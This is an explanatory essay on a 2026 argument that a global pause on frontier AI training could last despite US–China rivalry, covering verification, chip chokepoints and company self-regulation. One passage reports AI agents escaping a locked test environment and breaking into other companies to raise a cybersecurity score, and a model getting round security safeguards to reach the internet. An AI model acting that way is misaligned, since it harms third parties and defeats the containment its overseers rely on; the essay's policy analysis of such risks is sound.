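# The argument by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that a global AI pause could survive US–China rivalry

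## The October 2026 report and the debate it entered

In October 2026, economist Barry Eichengreen, statistician Will Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, published an op-ed about a global pause in training more powerful artificial intelligence. They considered whether governments could impose a pause and whether it would last while the United States and China compete for the lead. They replied to two objections and concluded that a properly implemented pause is likely sustainable, but they left policymakers to decide whether to have one.

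The op-ed draws on a longer interdisciplinary report about a global pause in training frontier AI models. Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries, distributed the op-ed. The Mexican newspaper Vanguardia ran it in Spanish on 15 October as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, and a New Zealand financial news site ran it in English as *How a pause on frontier AI could work*. Editors at both outlets used the line under the headline to highlight the few chokepoints in the supply chain for AI chips. In the Spanish version, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) begin with a warning from Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that AI threatens humanity's existence. They then say that others have gone further and called for a suspension of training.

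Eichengreen, the best known of the three, is a historian of the international monetary system. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), he traced the depth of the Great Depression partly to governments' failure to cooperate under the gold standard, and much of his work concerns the conditions under which rival states keep to common rules. Holliday works on logic and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and has co-written a paper on using that theory in AI alignment. Fithian works on statistical inference, especially how to draw valid conclusions when the same data have already shaped the question. None of them is known for work on arms control or semiconductors. Their argument depends on facts from both fields, so it has to be checked against specialists' findings.

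### What a pause on training would stop

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. The weights start out random. The developer's computers feed the model text and other data, measure how far off its predictions are, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

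All this takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or in numbers of chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip from 2022, would need 10^10 seconds, or roughly 317 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips, running without interruption or waste, would need a little under twelve days. Training a frontier model in a reasonable time therefore requires a very large number of advanced chips working together.

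When the training run ends, the developer copies the finished weights to other machines, which use them to answer users' questions without changing them. Engineers call this inference. A pause here means a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models. Inference would continue, so people could keep using the assistants and coding tools they already had.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, built this separation into a proposed treaty a year before the op-ed. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, while safe existing applications would stay available. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the draft emphasizes verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. It also restricts dangerous AI research,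 which a limit on training alone would not cover. This restriction matters more now than it would have a few years ago because existing models can write code and run experiments. A country could obey a ban on large training runs and still use its current models to develop better training methods for when the ban ended.

The 2026 debate often refers to pacing, a looser idea that is easy to confuse with a pause. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as controlling the date when AIs pass a chosen level of capability, either in one country or across the world. On that definition, a global pause is an extreme case in which AIs anywhere may not pass today's frontier until a date some years away. A government could also pace by delaying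 each new level a few months, which would not be a pause.

The distinction between a feasible pause and a sustainable one also bears on Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday's conclusion. A pause is feasible if governments can put it in place and enforce it with means they have or could soon build. It is sustainable if it lasts because the parties still have enough reason to comply. A feasible pause might still collapse within a year.

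### From the July letter to the September essay

People had called for slowing AI down before 2026, but that year the companies developing it began to do so too. On 4 June Anthropic released a research report, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement within two years, meaning they would design, train and improve their own successors with less and less human involvement. It called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. The Fudan commentary also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

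The employees' short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July. The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that capabilities run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to buy time. No company or country can easily do this alone, because each is under competitive pressure not to slow down unless others do. The world also currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

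They did not ask for a pause, or for anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording notably careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate in Washington. It reported that one of the researchers' central worries was the interaction between recursive self-improvement and misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from those its developers intended. The two are worse together because a misaligned model that helps to build its successor may pass on its misalignment at the stage when people are checking less of the work.

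Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatories because the list grew quickly. On 28 July, akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, Hsiao (2026) reported more than 1,100 employees and executives in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. The letter's page later gave a total of 1,386. The signatories include OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if it were international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

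The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, later separated the letter into three claims: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address them. The separation is useful because a reader can accept the account of the danger and still doubt the remedy. IFP's own recommendations include using the existing US dialogue with China on AI to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify them.

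A much more detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out the same month. It was the work of the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The year before, the group had published a scenario in which unchecked AI progress destroys humanity, and *Plan A* sets out what it would like to happen instead. Semafor reported that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research while the industry lays some groundwork for safe development. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers" and that enjoying the growth depended on avoiding the risks. Critics who want AI to advance faster had already attacked the idea.

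Plan A covers more than the pause. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the same group on 5 August, described it as an international effort to pace the frontier within a broader package of policies. In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but they thought that in reality it may be good to start with American rules and extend them abroad later, partly because slower progress in America would slow China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation).

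The debate reached the heads of the companies in September. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months.

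In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, an Associated Press article, Huamani (2026) called Amodei's plan the most detailed that any of the major figures had offered. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could observe safety practices from within. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Amodei also wanted government regulation, and coordination among the frontier companies with help from the United States and other democracies. The last part of the plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to win, but wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try".

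The replies were fast and mostly favourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said that they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as in favour. Altman's position was not new, since OpenAI had published a long text supporting mandatory national safety requirements and state legislation days before the essay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used for most AI work, had taken the opposite position two days before Amodei's essay. Huamani found that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. According to Parekh, Washington and Beijing did not take up the proposal.

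Agreement among competitors also raised suspicion. An article from The Conversation, which EconoTimes republished as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, had a headline questioning whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The suspicion is fair because the firms were preparing to sell shares, though a company can have a commercial reason to want a slowdown and still be right about the danger. A more practical difficulty was that new proposals appeared faster than anyone could settle the existing ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, lists five initiatives from a single month: the call for pacing, the evaluators inside companies, Microsoft AI's code of conduct for its own models, a strategy for Europe and a set of options from a United Nations panel. People could argue over the details of each.

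Nearly all of this concerned pacing. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday open with Amodei's warning, but he has never supported the position they examine. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be made safe. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

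The Berkeley authors published their op-ed between Amodei's two essays and addressed two objections to a global pause. One is that AI regulation cannot work, including self-regulation, in which AI companies set and police their own limits. The other is that the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind to keep a pause going.

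## What Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue

Eichengreen and colleagues have to answer both objections to reach their conclusion. If regulation cannot work, nobody can start a pause. Even if regulation works, a pause would collapse if the rivalry between the United States and China made either country too frightened to stay in.

Only a few points are on record from Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, and they do not yet form an argument because they don't connect chip manufacturing to the fears of the US and Chinese governments. The list below fills the gaps with the steps that seem most natural. The steps marked as reconstruction are not theirs, and their longer report may reach the conclusion differently.

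### The steps of the argument

1. Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes a very large number of advanced chips. (Reconstruction.)
2. The supply chain for AI chips has severe bottlenecks. (The authors.)
3. Governments that control the bottlenecks can therefore limit frontier training, and can find out about most attempts to evade the limits. (Reconstruction.)
4. So it is false that regulation cannot work. (The authors, though the route through step 3 is reconstruction.)
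5. A country that can check on its rival has less reason to fear that the rival is secretly pulling ahead. (Reconstruction.)
6. So the fear of falling behind need not stop the United States and China from keeping a pause going. (The authors, though the route through step 5 is reconstruction.)
7. A properly implemented pause is likely sustainable. (The authors.)
8. Whether to have one is for policymakers to decide. (The authors.)

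Step 4 requires less than the wording of the objection suggests. The objection is that no kind of regulation can work, including self-regulation, so a single kind that works is enough to refute it. Step 4 would hold even if AI companies were very bad at regulating themselves, as long as governments could regulate them effectively.

Step 3 combines two tasks. A government that controls a manufacturing bottleneck can refuse to supply new chips, but it must also find out how owners are using existing chips, which control of the bottleneck does not reveal. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated at present, but concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. A pause makes the second task harder in one respect. Because people go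 on using existing models, data centres stay full of chips that could be training a new model instead, and an inspector could not detect the difference just by counting chips.

Step 5 is about motives. Inspection can reassure a government that wants to avoid falling behind. It does much less for one that wants to be ahead, which would be tempted to cheat even if it were certain that its rival was not. The second objection that Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday discuss is about fear, the motive that inspection addresses best. An opponent could base the objection on ambition instead, which would make it harder to answer.

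The conclusion is qualified with "likely", so the steps need not be certain, but they must be fairly secure. Suppose a reader accepts the bottlenecks as a fact and gives steps 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 0.8 each, assuming in each case that the earlier steps hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.73. These figures measure only how much support this argument gives, since a pause could also last for reasons unrelated to chips, such as a frightening accident that might keep both governments compliant for years. Still, a reader who finds every step plausible but has ordinary doubts about each could end up close to even odds.

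### Feasible, sustainable and desirable

Step 7 concerns whether a pause would last (sustainability). People who oppose a pause often have a different objection, such as that governments could not set one up (feasibility) or that it would be bad (desirability). A pause is desirable if the world would be better off with it than without it, taking its drawbacks into account. A pause can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

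On 30 November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. A week later, according to the Agence France-Presse story in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), he supported one, provided that it was verifiable and included China. He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen, and especially unlikely to last, but that people should try. He may have changed his mind about whether a pause is desirable, or he may have had a different kind of pause in mind in November. Either way, he now goes further than Eichengreen and colleagues, who leave open whether a pause is worth having, and he disagrees with them about whether it would last.

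A pause can also be feasible without being durable. If Washington and Beijing agreed to halt training for five years at their few largest data centres and post inspectors at the gates, they could probably start with the means they have. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that such a pause might still not run its full term, because compute keeps growing even when everyone complies, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time each year. Suppose that a hidden cluster would need four years for a forbidden training run when the pause begins, and that the compute a cheat can hide doubles every year. A cheat who waits two years has four times as much compute and needs only one year for the run. Even though the inspectors are working as well as before, each government has less time to react if the other breaks out, and so less reason to trust the agreement.

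Such a pause might also be undesirable. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. That could happen if compute grew for five years during the pause and AI progress then restarted suddenly.

A pause that would be sustainable but not feasible is harder to find, though it is possible to imagine one. Suppose every AI chip in the world contained a tamper-proof meter that reported each training run to both governments at once. Neither side could cheat unnoticed, so each would keep a good reason to comply. But no company makes such a meter, and nobody could fit it to the millions of chips already in use. Many people would not want it either. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that at a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training, and the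 entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection doesn't address whether a pause could last. If anything, more thorough checking strengthens the objection while also making a pause more likely to last. How much surveillance a pause needs depends on what it forbids. Watching a few hundred very large data centres would put little burden on ordinary people, while watching what every researcher does with a few chips would come much closer to Hodak's description.

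### Hard cases for the definition of a pause

A pause, as defined earlier, is a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models. The definition leaves the baseline for "more capable" open, and proposals set it differently. PauseAI, a campaign group, fixes it at GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and would allow more powerful general systems only if developers can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training sets), if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, or if its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's. Today's frontier models are far beyond that baseline, so such a rule would forbid developers to train models like those they already have, whereas a halt at the present frontier would forbid only more capable ones.

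The pause covers further training of an existing model if it makes the model more capable than any before it, as more practice on programming problems might. This is the easiest case to decide in principle, but it is much harder in practice because developers use the same chips and much the same methods to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Most proposals call for that work to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock*, for instance, assumes that both countries continue safety research while capability stands still. An inspector who knows only how many operations a run used cannot tell whether it made the model safer or more capable. The inspector would have to see the training data, or test the model before and after the run.

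Developers can improve an AI system without more training by giving the model better tools, letting it work longer on each question, or having many copies work together. None of this changes the model's weights, so a halt on training would still allow it, and people could have noticeably more capable systems in the third year of a pause than in the first.

Distillation is a harder case because the answer depends on whose capability the pause freezes. If a Chinese company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger American one and ends up slightly below it, the world frontier has not moved. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong written ahead of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in late September 2026, distinguishes a freeze that holds each company at its current level from one that lets laggards catch up with the leader but go no further. The first would forbid this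 training run, and the second would allow it.

The choice between a company-by-company freeze and a common ceiling could decide who signs. The freeze would require the Chinese government to accept staying behind for as long as the pause lasted, while the common ceiling would require the United States to accept losing its lead. The common ceiling would also make cheating harder to spot, because companies catching up legally would need large training runs, so a large run would no longer be a sign of cheating. The working definition leaves this choice open, but a pause between rivals requires settling it.

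Algorithm research that needs only a few chips undermines any pause that relies on limiting compute. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, writes that a single company could stop only its frontier training runs, or could also stop small-scale research aimed at improving capabilities. Governments would face the same choice. If they allow the research, people will find ways to train a given model with less compute, and a fixed limit on operations will permit increasingly capable models. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 after four years, below PauseAI's limit of 10^25.

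Limiting the researchers' chips may not prevent this. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied 36 improvements to training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated in 2025 that about half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited either to eight leading chips or to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Governments that want to stop such work have to restrict the research itself and check that researchers have stopped. The bottlenecks in step 2 offer little help with checking, since eight chips are easy to hide and researchers do much of the work in their heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check.

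The last hard case is a military exemption, which both governments would have reasons to want. A civilian halt with such an exemption would not meet the definition of a pause, because either army could still train a model more capable than any so far. It might look like a pause from outside, since no company would be announcing new models. The exemption would also undo step 5. Each government would know that the other had a programme that inspectors could not visit, and the fear of falling behind without knowing it would be as strong as without an agreement. The exemption would probably be worse than a narrow gap in the rules, because a defence ministry could rent a company's data centre and classify the work.

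### A wider ban: the draft by Scher and colleagues

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues answers several of these questions, and it forbids much more than a halt at the frontier would. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. For further training of an existing model, the limit is lower, at 10^23 operations. Developers could do smaller runs, but they would have to declare those above 10^22 operations and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 operations.

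The draft also requires owners to place any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, under monitoring. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, sixteen chips running nonstop would need almost two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. A cluster too small to require monitoring could therefore break the limit only very slowly, at least with today's training methods.

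Better methods would weaken that protection, so the draft restricts research as well as training. It covers research that advances toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second group would include a technique for training a large model on many small computers in different places, even if the technique made no model more capable by itself. The restrictions have no fixed end date and are meant to last until AI development can go ahead without the dangers that led to them.

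Eichengreen and colleagues defend a pause in training frontier models. Their documented conclusion does not require a limit as low as 10^24 or a ban on research. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt step 7. A narrow halt is easier for governments to start, but capability, or the means of cheating, could still grow while everyone complied. The wider ban closes more of the routes to that growth, so it seems more likely to last. It is also harder to set up, because governments would have to check on researchers as well as data centres, and Hodak's complaint applies to it more strongly. Scher and colleagues think their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

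Lifland names the same draft, under the label "Plan S", as one of two possible models for an international deal. The other is his own group's Plan A. So even people who want such a deal have not agreed on its scope, and anyone arguing that a pause would last has to specify which pause they mean.

### What "properly implemented" has to mean

Eichengreen and colleagues claim only that a properly implemented pause would last. How strong that claim is depends on what "properly implemented" means. If it means that every important country takes part throughout and that verification reliably catches cheats, then such a pause would last almost by definition. The claim would be true, but policymakers could not learn from it whether they could implement a pause that way.

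Suppose a pause begins in 2028 and China leaves it in 2030. A defender of the claim could say that the pause had not been properly implemented, because the verification was evidently too weak to keep China in. If defenders can always give that reply, no event could count against the claim.

The conclusion can be read as a substantial prediction that countries would probably stay in a pause that had full participation and working verification. On this reading, "full participation" means only that all the important countries join at the start, and "working verification" means only that inspectors have a good chance of noticing a violation. Neither guarantees that anyone stays. A country could join, receive honest reports that its rival was complying, and leave anyway because a new government wanted the lead or because its companies were losing money. Steps 5 and 6 are the part of the argument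 that would support the prediction.

For this reading to work, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (or anyone who takes up their argument) would have to describe the pause without assuming that it lasts. They would have to name the countries that must join and say whether the pause could begin with the United States and China alone. They would also have to settle the hard cases, above all distillation and small-scale research. The verification standard needs a figure, such as a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips within six months. Readers could then judge separately whether inspectors could meet that standard and whether meeting it would be enough to keep both countries in the pause. The description should also include the response to a violation, since a country that has caught its rival needs some option short of ending the pause.

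Duration matters just as much, because sustaining a pause for ten years is a very different achievement from sustaining one for six months. Every pause is temporary by definition, so "sustainable" has to mean that it lasts until some agreed point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the ending of an agreement as a separate subject, and the conditions it considers include a period without AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI development project. A pause that ends when one of these conditions is met may have to survive several changes of government, while a fixed end date lets each side prepare for that date, perhaps by stockpiling chips.

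Plan A is an example of a fuller description. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it as a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. Nearly every part of the plan is open to doubt, but it is specific enough to test, for example by examining, as the paper does, whether five years of growth in compute would leave too little time to respond to cheating.

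A fuller description also raises the question of feasibility again. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote in July that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier, and a verified pause would need many of the same tools. So step 7 could be correct about a pause that nobody can yet put in place. Feasibility may also change over time, in either direction. Engineers may find better ways to verify a pause, but *The Closing Window* warns that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if production spread to more places. It considers a way of making AI chips without today's huge factories unlikely in the near term. If governments wait, a pause that is feasible in 2027 might be infeasible ten years later.

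### What the authors leave to policymakers

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday leave the decision to policymakers and do not say that a pause is desirable. They could consistently oppose one, for example if they thought that the lost benefits outweighed the reduction in risk or that the right time had not come. But if their argument is right, a government that decides against a pause needs a reason other than that it would be bound to collapse.

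The position resembles a distinction in the work of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it, and lists it beside progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risk. This ability can be worth having even if governments hope never to use it, and someone can argue that they have it, or could acquire it, without telling them to use it now.

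However, whether a pause is desirable depends partly on how long it would last and how much surveillance it would take, and both depend on how governments implement it. If policymakers choose the implementation, they also choose whether Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday's conclusion applies. Leicht has a related worry that unless people work out now how to put pacing into operation, policymakers will later adopt a flawed version. A government could cite the op-ed in support of a pause with a military exemption and weak inspections, and Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday could fairly answer that they never said such a pause would last. Their answer would be stronger if they had said beforehand what such a pause lacked.

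Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday can leave policymakers to decide whether to start a pause, but their claim that a pause is likely sustainable is a prediction about how policymakers will behave once it starts. It implies that leaders in Washington and Beijing, including leaders who have not yet taken office, will probably keep choosing to comply.

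## The objection that regulation and self-regulation cannot work

Leaders in Washington and Beijing can sustain a pause only if they can hold AI developers to it. People who doubt that they can usually argue that companies will not hold back while their rivals advance, that governments write and enforce rules too slowly, or that companies will shape whatever rules do appear. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

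Many of the people who make this complaint about AI companies work for them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In June Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In such a dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.

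Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Another worry is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported a version of this worry from critics who think a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up.

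### The working group's answer

Fithian and Holliday led the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, which drafted the longer report behind the op-ed. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the report's executive summary. The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect cheating within a reasonable time. It asks whether a pause of at least a decade is feasible.

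Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday respond to this objection by proposing a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make chips that can run only approved models. Over time, governments would also retire most or all of the older chips. The group gives two main reasons for thinking this could work. The supply chain has several chokepoints, which help governments enforce rules on production. And unless someone discovers a much better training method, anyone cheating would need a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity for months or years to advance the frontier significantly.

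If the hardware worked as described, companies' intentions would matter much less, because a company that wanted to race could not buy the chips. Slow government would also matter less, because officials would only have to keep up with a small number of factories, which change more slowly than training methods.

Capture is harder to deal with this way. Someone would have to decide which models the new chips may run, and the obvious candidates are the models people already use. Today's leading companies might then sell the only permitted products for ten years.

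The assumption about world leaders also limits the answer, which addresses only the objection that governments could not enforce a pause even if they wanted one. Many sceptics think that governments will not want one, and chip design does not affect whether they will.

### Companies that stopped by themselves

Anthropic's record gives the pessimists some support. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported that month. A promise to stop is easy to make until the time to stop gets close, and Anthropic dropped its promise less than four months before its June warning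 about recursive self-improvement. Its stated worry about less cautious rivals may well be sincere, and even correct, but a rule that a company abandons when rivals keep going cannot sustain a pause.

Still, AI companies do sometimes pause or delay training. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. They had broken into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

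Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

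Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped on their own, so the claim that no company will ever do so is false. If Anthropic's lead were three months, its six-week delay would have used up about half of it. But a ten-year pause would be about 87 times as long as that delay. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop in July, because its agents had just broken into other firms and it needed to fix its security before training anything stronger. And each company chose for itself when to stop and when to resume.

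According to Lotz, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Lifland and colleagues propose a similar legal rule and suggest a wait of about nine months, roughly twenty times as long.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more hopeful account of self-regulation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's testimony about his own firm, but the mechanism is believable for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that copies a rival's safety testing gains recruits and loses perhaps a few weeks. But few recruits would justify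 copying a long halt in training, which may lose the company its place at the frontier.

### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

People who agree that the danger is grave disagree about whether one company should stop even if its rivals carry on. The essayist Scott Alexander attacked the idea in "Against SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA hold that a company worried about alignment must stop whether or not it expects the race to go on without it. They also hold that its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China keeps racing. Alexander adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

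In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best option and people should try for it, but it probably won't happen. A large share of the good outcomes would then come from worlds without a pause, where a lot depends on how careful the leading developers are. If the careful ones have stopped and their careful employees have quit, other people will be in charge.

Irving replied on 3 November that Alexander had argued against a strawman. In the version of a pause that Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research and defines the halt to suit its own teams. It moves staff to alignment and products, so it doesn't have to dismiss anyone. If the halt does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

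Some invented figures illustrate how Alexander and Irving differ. Suppose a global pause has a 20 percent chance of happening and would give a 95 percent chance of a good outcome. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent if careful companies lead and 50 percent if careless ones do. If the careful companies keep going, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 75 percent. Suppose also that stopping raises the chance of a global pause to 30 percent. If the careful companies stop for good, the overall chance falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 64 percent, which is Alexander's point. If they resume after a short halt and lose only a little of their lead, the 70 percent might fall to 68, and the overall chance is about 76 percent. On these figures, Irving's halt is worth trying as long as it makes a global pause more likely and the chance of a good outcome without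 one stays above about 66 percent.

Irving also questions whether a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than an actual pause. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until the others agree, but he argues that the promise requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. His own plan has a similar weakness. If a rival stops its large training runs but continues small experiments, the company that stopped first has to decide whether the rival has followed.

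Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, agrees with Alexander. He argues that developers need a lead to take burdensome precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate, because in both, the self-described good guys accelerate to be ahead of the bad guys. If he is right, rivals have no reason to find a careful leader less threatening than an ambitious one. Mowshowitz mostly disagrees with Alexander but thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen.

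Alexander and Irving are closer than the exchange suggests. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that his second choice, after a mutual pause that includes governments, is for the companies most concerned about alignment to work out a pause among themselves. Irving accepts that a company may have to resume. They still disagree about whether one company should pause first. The halts of 2026 don't settle this, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced that its return to training depended on what rivals did. The early American pause that Lifland wants would be a national version of the experiment of pausing first. It would show China that the United States was serious. American companies would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

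### The recombinant DNA moratorium

At least once, scientists have stopped their own research first and persuaded others to follow. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring experiments that would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

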